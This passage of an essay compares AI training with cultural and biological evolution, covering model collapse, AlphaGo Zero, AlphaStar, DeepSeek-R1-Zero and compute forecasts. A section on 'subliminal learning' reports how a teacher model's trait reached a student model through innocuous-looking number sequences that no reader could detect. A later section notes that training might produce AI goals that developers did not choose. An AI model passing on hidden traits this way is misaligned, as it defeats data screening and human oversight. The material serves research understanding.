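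The researchers then ran four more chains with one change. Whenever someone used the same name for several pictures, the next person's lesson included that name with only one of them. This filter stood in for a speaker's need to be understood. The four chains ended with 12 to 23 names. In one chain, the names came to have one part for colour, one for shape and one for movement. Nobody had designed this system, and the learners didn't know about the filter.

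Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten a story, then to shorten the result, and then to shorten it once more. The stories came from earlier experiments with people, and ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had. It kept threats about 52 percentage points more often than other statements about a product, but it kept details that fitted gender stereotypes only about 6 points more often than details that didn't. It also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively, such as whether a man who takes an old woman's bag is helping her or robbing her.

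Acerbi and Stubbersfield think people have these preferences partly because they were useful during human evolution, whereas ChatGPT picked them up from text that people with those preferences had written and passed on. That supports the comparison with cultural inheritance. But most of the change came in the first summary, so the experiment is better evidence of how ChatGPT summarises than of what happens over long chains of retelling. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did find that biases too small to notice in one text can build up over many retellings.

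Neither study changed any model's weights. Researchers have to train each model on the previous model's output to find out what happens to a culture of models.

### How repeated sampling loses rare items

Suppose a collection has 100 passages, and only one of them explains how to prepare seal meat. A perfect model learns the exact proportions and writes 100 new passages. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being about seal meat, so the chance that none of them is comes to

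0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the subject is missing from the new passages, a model trained only on them can't learn about it or bring it back. If the subject survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53 per cent after two rounds, 73 per cent after five and 84 per cent after ten. A subject that fills half the collection has almost no chance of disappearing.

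Now suppose that 20 of the 100 passages are each the only one on their subject. On average, about 7 of these subjects disappear in the first round and 17 by the tenth. The three that remain have grown by chance to about six passages each, so the collection still has around 20 passages on unusual subjects, and someone who checked only that total would miss the loss.

Biologists call this process genetic drift, in which chance removes gene variants from a population even when none is better than another. In its simplest form, a chain of models behaves like evolution without selection. If all 100 passages were different at the start, copies of one would replace all the others after about 200 rounds, on average. A larger collection would take proportionally longer. A collection of trillions of tokens is therefore in little danger of becoming completely uniform, but something that appears only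 once can vanish in the first round.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called such degradation model collapse. Real models also make learning errors, which add to the sampling losses. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They gave it each stretch of 64 tokens, had it generate the next 64, and trained the next model on that output. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The first model's perplexity on real articles was 34, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Later models were worse, with perplexities 20 to 28 points higher. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

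The damage was minor, however, when the researchers mixed a random 10 per cent of the original articles into every round. They concluded that developers need to keep access to the original data and continue finding new text that models did not write.

### Adding to the old text or replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that old web pages don't disappear when chatbots write new ones. They pretrained small models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The next model's prediction error grew with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The larger size of the combined collection didn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large collections of only generated stories still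 got worse, though more slowly.

They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression. If c is the first model's error, then after n rounds

error with replacement = c × n

error with accumulation = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds 1.645. After ten rounds the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation, and after a hundred it is 100c and 1.63c. Accumulation limits the error because the data added in round i make up only 1/i of the collection at that point, and squaring the error reduces their effect to 1/i².

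In the tenth round of accumulation, the original text makes up a tenth of the collection, the same share that Shumailov and colleagues kept in their milder experiment, so the two papers' results agree better than their titles suggest. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original children's stories, so the accumulation test shows the value of keeping a fixed source, not of keeping human writing in particular.

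By Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition, models avoid collapse as long as their error doesn't grow without limit. In their experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when they kept the earlier data and added generated pictures to it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a result that models trained on accumulated data end up worse than a model trained only on real data.

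Part of the dispute is about what counts as model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. When an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, one team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said it was not collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer had also worked on the accumulation study. He and his colleagues concluded that the most catastrophic predictions assume unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all the old data, but that the loss of rare material is a real threat.

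More recent work examines what determines the outcome of training on model output. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) identifies the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers keep, and how the amount of data changes over time. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. In its analysis, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources.

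### Checking generated text before training on it

Developers can also discard bad output before training on it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which generated data that had passed a check was much better for training than unchecked data, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written data. This makes sense where the check is reliable, because it adds information that the model's own samples lack. For example, running generated code can show whether it works.

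According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), a perfect checker could keep a chain of models stable, but one that covers only a narrow part of the subject rejects good material outside that part, which speeds up the loss of variety. Similarly, an editor who judged every recipe by what people eat in the tropics might remove the seal meat before it was lost by chance.

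In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu tested whether Kirby and colleagues' findings carry over to language models. They ran chains of ten generations with two models of about seven billion weights. Each generation started from the same pretrained network and trained on passages the previous generation had written. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

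In other chains, a larger model graded the passages, for instance on whether a reader could recover their information, and only the best 70 per cent went on to the next generation. This maintained the consistency between form and meaning, while keeping a random 70 per cent did not. The filter against ambiguous names had a similar effect on Kirby and colleagues' languages. But the grader was a language model, so the passages may have stayed useful to models but less so to people. The study is a preprint that reports success on all five of its predictions, and other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

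### Traits that pass through unrelated data

These filters all assume that a reader can judge a passage by its content. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case where this assumption fails. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on these numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession anyway, and when asked for its favourite animal it might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

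Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer worked only when the teacher and student were built on the same starting network. A plausible explanation is that the instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and training moves the student's weights to match them. In a network with the same starting weights, the adjustments that reproduce those numbers would also tend to produce the talk about cats. In an unrelated network, the numbers and the talk about cats would depend on different weights, so learning the numbers would not have this side effect.

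The transfer of the cat obsession looks more like inheritance within a lineage than like culture. Anyone who knows the language can learn from a recipe, or read it and decide to ignore it. The obsession reaches only close relatives of the teacher model, much as a gene has its normal effect only in a suitable cell, and no reader can find it in the data. But the teacher acquired its obsession from a prompt moments earlier, so the inheritance would be Lamarckian, as in Shuvaev and colleagues' g-networks.

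It isn't clear how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may not occur when developers train all the weights, as they do in pretraining. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

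### Karpathy on collapse and culture among models

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that he would like models to read more as people do. For a person, he said, a book is a set of prompts for thinking, or for talking with friends at a book club. A model could write about a chapter and then train on what it wrote. But he expected a model to get much worse if it did this for long, because its samples are "silently collapsed". Each one looks reasonable, but ten of them are much the same, and he gave the example of ChatGPT, which he said had about three jokes.

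The loss of variety can begin before any model is trained on another model's text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results suggest that this early loss would make a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's text, deteriorate faster. In their experiments where each model's text replaced the earlier training data, the error grew more quickly when they set the models to favour the most probable tokens.

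Karpathy thought developers could probably make models' output more varied, but that pushing too hard might make models use very rare words or invent their own language. He suspected that companies put little effort into this because most tasks don't need variety. He also thought people collapse as they age, returning to the same thoughts, and that talking to others helps. His view of people is speculative, but conversation does bring in someone with different experience, which a second copy of the same model can't offer. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that variety among models helps in a similar way. It also cites earlier studies in which larger models and data sets made collapse worse, so developers can't rely on scale to solve the problem.

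Patel suggested that models get the benefits of culture without having to develop it themselves. People may have needed some 50,000 years to build up a way of accumulating knowledge, whereas a new model can train on the same text as its predecessor, or on its predecessor's output. Karpathy partly agreed. He said models inherit human culture but had none of their own, meaning a growing store of knowledge that they keep for their own purposes. He thought the simplest version would be a giant scratchpad that a model edits as it works, and he asked why a model couldn't write a book for other models. He thought they weren't ready, and called them "savant kids" who produce convincing text without really knowing what they are doing.

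The experiments suggest that models writing for other models would need both a scratchpad and some way to tell which notes are worth keeping. By the end of Kirby and colleagues' unfiltered chains, participants passed languages on very faithfully, but one of those languages had only two words.

### What records, selection and checking contribute

Human cultures protect rare knowledge partly by keeping records. A technique unused for a century can survive in one library book, and a single reader can revive it. Developers can do this better than any library, because they can store an exact copy of the web from before chatbots and use it in every future training run. But records preserve knowledge without adding to it. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' equation, keeping the old data limits how much the error grows, but the error never falls below the first model's.

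In a human culture, many people choose independently whom to copy, so a practice that one village drops may survive in another. A few companies choose most of the training text for the leading models, and if they use similar filters, they may all discard the same kinds of text.

To improve on what earlier generations knew, a new generation needs information from outside the text, such as the result of a real hunt or the output of a program that checks answers. In mathematics and programming, where such programs exist, model-generated data may eventually improve a model more than human examples do. No program can check whether a joke is funny or a historical judgment is fair. A grader trained on people's opinions can only approximate an answer, so in such fields new models will probably still depend on new human writing.

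## AlphaGo Zero and whether human data is needed at the start

If new models need information from outside the text to improve on earlier ones, perhaps they could do without the text. Board games offer a partial test, because the rules determine who wins and nobody has to judge. The AI company DeepMind built a program that learned Go from human games and then by playing itself, and later built another that learned only by playing itself.

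### Two ways to learn Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, first learned to predict human experts' moves in 30 million positions from their games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It then improved by playing against itself, and in March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

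AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, skipped the human games. It started with random weights and placed stones at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none, as Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) reports. It learned by repeating these steps:

1. For each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, using its network to suggest moves and to estimate who is winning. This is called a tree search, because the possible replies branch.
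2. It records how often the search tried each move. Moves that lead to good positions get more tries.
3. It plays the game to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
4. The network trains to predict both the search's preferences and the winner, and the improved network guides the next search.

Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of z, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and p is the probability the network gave each move.

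The second term is almost the same as the pretraining loss. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the search runs 1,200, 300 and 100 of its 1,600 simulations on them. The targets are then about 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, so training raises the first probability and lowers the other two. The target in pretraining is whatever a person wrote next, whereas in AlphaGo Zero it is the result of the program's own search, which is usually better than the network's first guess.

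A game of Go provides only one result, at the end, but AlphaGo Zero's search provides a detailed target at every move. This avoids much of the problem that Karpathy compared to sucking supervision through a straw. The search works because the program knows exactly what position each move will lead to.

### What the human games were worth

The score of 100 to 0 overstates the case against human data, because the two programs differed in other ways. According to Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, the new program used one network instead of two, took only the stones as input, with no hand-designed features, and did not evaluate positions by finishing games with fast random moves. It also used a newer type of network, which seems to account for a large part of the improvement, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022).

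The same textbook describes a fairer comparison, in which DeepMind trained a network of similar design on human expert games and gave it the same kind of search. This network was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it after about 20 hours. The network trained on human games levelled off at an Elo rating of about 3,500, while the self-play network passed 4,000. A lead of 500 Elo points means winning about 95 per cent of games.

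The network trained on human games was nevertheless better at predicting expert moves, and it stayed better throughout training. A network can play better by departing from human moves, but a measure of imitation counts each such departure as an error. Pretraining has the same limitation. A model that always predicted the correct proof would be worse at predicting a collection of students' homework than one that also predicted their mistakes.

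The AlphaGo Zero experiment compared imitation alone with self-play alone, whereas developers of language models use imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. The closest case in Go is AlphaGo Master, a later version of AlphaGo that beat the world number one, Ke Jie. Silver and Hassabis say that the versions before AlphaGo Zero began with human games, and their chart shows an Elo rating of about 4,800 for Master. A larger AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days. Starting from human games didn't prevent superhuman play. To find out whether it limited Master's strength, DeepMind would have had to train two otherwise identical programs by self-play, after training only one of them on human games.

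Self-play can also rediscover parts of a culture. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Without seeing any human games, AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the most popular human chess openings and played each of them often at some point in training. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, though it had 5,000 specialised processors generating games. A learner may not need a culture when it can search that fast and what it has to discover follows from a short set of rules.

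### What AlphaGo Zero inherited from its designers

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that its designers had built in a great deal. He proposed describing any mind as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be very small. AlphaGo Zero was born, so to speak, with the rules of Go, the layout of the board and a tree search. Its network design assumed that a pattern of stones means much the same wherever it appears, and its training made use of the board's symmetry. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games started without the rules of any game, a game-specific layout, the use of symmetry or a tree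 search, and learned from the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. Marcus inferred that much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its built-in structure, although he was only guessing that the Atari program would have failed at Go.

AlphaZero is a partial reply to him, because it mastered three games without using symmetry. But it kept the rules and the search, and Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. AlphaGo Zero had no cultural inheritance, but its designers gave it something like an evolved one. Karpathy's reply to Sutton, that animals don't start blank either, applies here too.

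The search was especially important. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, but the same network was rated 3,055 without it. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) puts top professionals at roughly 3,600 to 3,800. Ratings from different groups of players are only loosely comparable, but by these figures, 40 days of self-play produced superhuman play only when combined with a search method that people had designed.

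AlphaGo Zero's training also included a step that resembles natural selection. After each round of training, the new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55 per cent of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this step and updated a single network continuously. It still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days in 60 games out of 100, so gradient descent apparently didn't require the selection step.

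### StarCraft and the need for replays

DeepMind's next major game program, AlphaStar, did need human data. StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and command hundreds of units at once. AlphaStar first learned to predict the actions in recordings of human games. It then trained for 44 days by reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that imitation alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players, and that the final version was better than 99.8 per cent.

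They also tested what the human data contributed, using a simplified setup with one map, one type of army and less training. They set the rating of a program that never acts at zero, and on this scale the game's own "very easy" opponent rated 418.

| How the program used human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1,020 |
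| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program was worse than the game's weakest built-in opponent. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points to imitation alone, and most of the further improvement came when the researchers kept pulling the program back towards human play. The program therefore needed human data throughout training, while the word "prior" suggests only a starting point. This makes the comparison with evolution less exact, because a zebra foal's genes don't keep correcting its running towards the average zebra's.

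Several differences help explain why Go could do without human games and StarCraft could not:

- *Size of the search.* A Go player has at most 362 options, counting a pass. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ at each step, and had to take thousands of actions before learning whether it had won.
- *Looking ahead.* Go players can see the whole board. StarCraft hides much of what the opponent is doing, and *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that AlphaStar used no search-based planning. It therefore had no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's detailed target at every move.
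- *Finding new strategies.* A program that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries aircraft. Vinyals and colleagues think random exploration is very unlikely to hit on the long sequence of steps that makes aircraft pay off.
- *Going in circles.* One strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program playing itself can move between them forever without improving.

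The aircraft problem resembles Henrich's seal hunt, where a learner who changes one step at a time may never reach a procedure that works only as a whole. The clarity of the reward does not explain the difference between Go and StarCraft, because both games end in an undisputed result. The lack of a simulator does not explain it either, because StarCraft is software and each version of AlphaStar could play up to 200 years of it. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says that a program would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge. The experiment supports this for the amount of training that DeepMind tried, but does not show that it holds for every amount.

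Language looks more like StarCraft in this respect. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible answers of only five tokens. Self-play guarantees a beginner some wins because its opponent is equally bad, but a mathematics problem doesn't get easier to match the learner, so a network with random weights would almost never earn a reward for solving one. Outside games and mathematics, there is often no exact simulator and no undisputed winner.

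### Sutton's objection and the bitter lesson

Sutton nevertheless thinks human text is the wrong place to start, because a prior has to be a guess about some truth. He told Patel that a language model gets no feedback on whether its response to a user was right. Patel pointed out that a model can predict a user's response if asked. Sutton answered that this isn't a prediction "in the substantive sense", because an unexpected response doesn't change the model.

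Patel then proposed next-token prediction as the model's goal. Sutton rejected this as well, arguing that predicting tokens has no effect on the world because they arrive whatever the model predicts. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is the one that brings reward, and a learner can test any advice from people against that standard.

Sutton is right about a deployed model whose weights no longer change. His claim that there is no truth for the prior to be about is harder to accept. During pretraining there is a correct next token, though it is correct only as a record of what somebody wrote. AlphaStar also shows that predicting people's actions can prepare a program to pursue a goal. Its first stage was trained only to match human moves, with no reward for winning, but reinforcement learning worked far better after that stage than without it.

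Sutton could accept that example, since he allows people to supply prior knowledge once a goal exists, and StarCraft has one. Language models get goals in post-training, such as finding a correct proof. His remaining objection is that these goals are narrow and that the models stop learning once deployed. He also argued that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so it has to learn about its own clients and surroundings while in use.

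In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI methods that make good use of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He attributes AlphaZero's advantage over AlphaGo to dropping human knowledge. He told Patel that language models are an odd case because they use enormous amounts of computation but also put in "lots of human knowledge". They improve as developers add more text, until the text runs out. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, in a period that he and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, call the "era of experience".

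When Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience later, Sutton said this was possible in principle but had always turned out badly in practice. He suggested that researchers get locked into the approach they know, though he said he was speculating. This explanation is about researchers' habits, so it could be correct even if human data gives every network a better start. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that might not hold for the next 70.

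AlphaGo Zero is a good example of Sutton's "bitter lesson", but AlphaStar, which came two years later and learned from human replays, fits it less well. One could reply that AlphaStar only lacked computing power, and that a program without replays will eventually overtake it. But developers can't use the lesson to decide whether human data is worth using now, because it doesn't specify when this should happen.

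### Patel's replies and the fossil-fuel comparison

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning aren't different in kind. He described imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, where the model guesses a token and earns a reward for predicting well.

The mathematics bears this out up to a point. Suppose a model picks a token at random from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability of the true token, the average update is

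p × (the update from ordinary pretraining)

Both methods push the weights in the same direction, but the push from the reward is weaker whenever the model doesn't already expect the right answer. If the model gives the right token a probability of one in a thousand, the push is a thousand times weaker.

The equation also leaves out the difference Sutton cares about. An action in a game changes what happens next, but in pretraining the program supplies the true token whatever the network guesses. A network can therefore learn to continue human text without ever dealing with the results of its own mistakes.

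Patel also argues from a comparison Sutskever made in a talk, where he likened pretraining data to fossil fuels. Patel took this to mean that a resource can run out and still be worth using. In his view, a civilisation could not have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels, and needed a cheap fuel in between. He agrees with Sutton that a method which needs no initial knowledge will probably win in the end, but denies that anyone has to start with it. AlphaGo was superhuman even though it learned from human games, and he thinks that with enough scale such data stops helping much but isn't actively harmful.

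The history of Go programs offers doubtful support for the claim that human data is a necessary stage. Self-play predates AlphaGo. In 1992, IBM researchers had TD-Gammon learn backgammon by playing itself, and Sutton described AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up version of that work. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it curious that DeepMind built the complicated AlphaGo before the simpler AlphaGo Zero. Perhaps its engineers had to learn from the first program how to build the second. Marcus notes that ten of the 17 people who wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper had also worked on the original AlphaGo paper. If the engineers did need that experience, human games helped them develop AlphaGo Zero, even though its network learned without them.

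The case that human data is needed at the start is stronger for language models. Patel points out that developers have used reinforcement learning to produce models that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole applications. He argues that they could not have started from random weights, because of the cold start problem that Karpathy described.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and what reward adds

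DeepSeek trained R1-Zero (2025) to reason by reinforcement learning without first showing it human demonstrations, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. But R1-Zero began as a pretrained language model, so it had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions. Its training order is closer to that of AlphaGo, which imitated people first and then practised. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can learn to reason without a separate demonstration stage, but not that it can do so without pretraining on human writing.

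Researchers dispute whether training of this kind adds abilities or only draws out those that a model already has from pretraining. One way to investigate is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate on the first attempt to 70 per cent, the model becomes far more useful, but the original model could already solve the problem. If the original success rate is one in a million, all 256 attempts will almost certainly fail, and a solution after training looks like a new ability.

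The difference is one of degree, however. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so in principle it can already produce any proof. "Already has the ability" therefore has to mean that it succeeds within some number of attempts that researchers choose. A model can also succeed by luck. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, 256 random guesses would include it about 23 per cent of the time, so a fair test has to check the reasoning as well.

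Training with reward is also most effective when the original model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts regularly produces correct answers to reward, but one that solves it once in a million attempts almost never does. Developers can extend the range of problems a model learns to solve by starting with easier ones, since each skill may make the next one more likely. Repeating this many times could produce results that the original model would not have reached in any realistic number of attempts. AlphaGo is at least one case where practice took a program past the people it had copied. It began by imitating experts and went on to beat a champion, although it could use self-play and an exact set of rules.

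Sutton also told Patel that nobody knows exactly what data a large model was trained on, so it is hard to say whether a correct answer shows general ability or something close to memorization.

### A decisive test

An experiment could separate these possibilities by training three networks with the same architecture on the same wide range of tasks, with the same rewards. The first would start with random weights, the second would be pretrained on human text, and the third would be pretrained on artificial data such as the output of random programs, which Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich used to produce a network that could learn without any human culture. All three would get the same total computation, including any used in pretraining.

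If only the second network, trained on text, made progress, human knowledge would be necessary, at least at that scale. If the third network did as well as the second, a network would need a general ability to learn at the start, as evolution provides, and the cultural content would be replaceable. If the first network caught up with both, Sutton would be right that the head start was never needed. The researchers would have to keep training the networks until they stopped improving, since the network trained on human Go games was also ahead for the first 20 hours. They would also have to avoid tasks with instructions in English, because only the network trained on text could read them.

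A cheaper experiment would test how much a model can discover after training on human text. Patel, setting out what he takes to be Sutton's position, suggests that a model trained on the text available in 1900 could not come up with relativity. Researchers could train such a model and then add reinforcement learning on physics problems from that time. But the model might fail only because too little text survives from before 1900 to train a strong one.

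Nobody appears to have trained a general agent without human data. AlphaZero's algorithm was general, but each trained network played one game. Patel asked Sutton whether this showed a limit of reinforcement learning, and Sutton said that DeepMind had not tried to build one agent for all the games. He also conceded that no current method is good at transferring what a system learns in one situation to another. People do this better, but they have an evolved brain and a culture, so their ability isn't evidence that experience alone would be enough.

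## Predictions drawn from the comparison about training compute and AI goals

Producing a capable adult takes a few decades of learning if counted from birth, or hundreds of millions of years if the evolution of the brain is included. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used both figures to forecast when AI would transform the world. Other writers have used evolution to predict AI systems' goals. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception, so training might also produce AI with goals its developers didn't choose.

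### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She counted computation in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated the computation behind it in several ways, which she called anchors.

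The lifetime anchor counts what one brain does while a person grows up. Cotra assumed 10¹⁵ operations a second and a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

The evolution anchor counts the work of every nervous system since the first neurons, which appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ operations a second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

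10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ operations

Worms dominate the total because there are so many of them. Cotra estimates that today's nematodes together perform about 10²⁵ operations a second, slightly more than all human brains.

These two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and Cotra put most of her weight on estimates in between. The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million, but runs on about as much computation as a brain. It also assumes that training must produce the ability to learn over years, as evolution did, so each trial lasts about five years of the learner's time. Cotra's median for this anchor, 3 × 10³³ operations, corresponds to roughly two billion such trials. She doubted that researchers could soon design a network that capable with so few parameters. But she thought the genome might indicate how much of an ordinary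 network's training would need such long trials.

Her other three anchors assume an ordinary neural network that uses about as much computation as a brain. They differ in how long it takes during training to see whether a change to the network helped. The result is immediate when the network is learning to predict the next word, but it might take years when the network is learning to run a company.

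| Anchor | Cotra's median, in operations | Her weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She left the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that even evolution's total would be too little.

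Cotra set the lifetime median at 10,000 times the raw figure of 10²⁴, partly because babies may be born with useful priors, such as a sense of what faces look like, that a model would have to learn. She also noted that GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. She lowered the probability of small totals because companies could already afford them and nobody had produced a transformative model.

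Scott Alexander reported in his review *Biological Anchors* that combining the anchors with forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

### Actual training runs in lifetimes

Training runs passed the raw lifetime anchor several years ago. *Grokking bioanchors* (Epoch AI, 2022) gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for Google's PaLM, or two and a half lifetimes. Epoch, which tracks the computing power used in AI, has since estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (20 lifetimes) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 (500 lifetimes). Grok 4's total includes a lot of reinforcement learning. These are outside estimates because companies rarely publish the numbers, and newer models may have used more.

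Training runs still use far less computation than evolution did. Grok 4's training used about one part in 200 trillion of Cotra's estimate for evolution, or 50 seconds of evolution at 10²⁵ operations a second. If developers had to match evolution's computation to match its results, Grok 4 should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Cotra made the same point in 2020 about AlphaStar, whose training she estimated was equivalent to less than a second of evolution.

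The comparison with a lifetime depends heavily on what one measures. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 needed

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

On Cotra's figures, training Llama 3 took only as much computation as a human brain does in six lifetimes. But a person would need 5,000 lifetimes to read its 15 trillion training tokens at the speed Cotra assumed when discussing GPT-3. The two figures differ because, by her estimates, a brain does about 800 times as much computation per word as Llama 3 did in training. This is consistent with Sutskever's suggestion that people learn more from each example by computing more, though estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain.

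### Yudkowsky's criticism

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, attacked the whole approach. He opened with an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had forecast strong AI for about 2010. His main objection was that brains and computers use resources so differently that the needs of one can't be used to predict the needs of the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but that doesn't mean human-level AI had to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected new methods to make calculations based on existing methods obsolete.

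According to Alexander's review, when Yudkowsky did consider which anchor was right, he placed it somewhere between evolution, which finds improvements blindly, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can out of its data. Amodei, who had been a technical adviser on Cotra's report, later put pretraining in the same place, though Cotra cautioned against treating the report as his view. This placement may be a reasonable description of how pretraining works, but it barely narrows the estimate of computation, because almost any plausible answer lies in that range.

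Part of this criticism does not apply to Cotra's calculation if it is only meant to set a rough upper limit. She gave a 90 per cent chance that evolution's total computation, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods. A new method might need far less computation, as Yudkowsky expected, without making the limit wrong.

But evolution's total may not be a safe upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* points out that it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which animals evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected attempts to correct for this. One put the extra computation at anywhere from 5 × 10²⁷ operations to at least 4 × 10²⁹, and for this one they left the total at about 10⁴¹. Simulating every molecule on Earth would instead bring it to 10⁶⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated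 their own upper limit, 2 × 10⁴⁰, from the solar energy that reaches Earth and the human body's efficiency at turning energy into computation. The estimates vary so much mainly because nobody knows how detailed an environment must be for intelligence to evolve in it.

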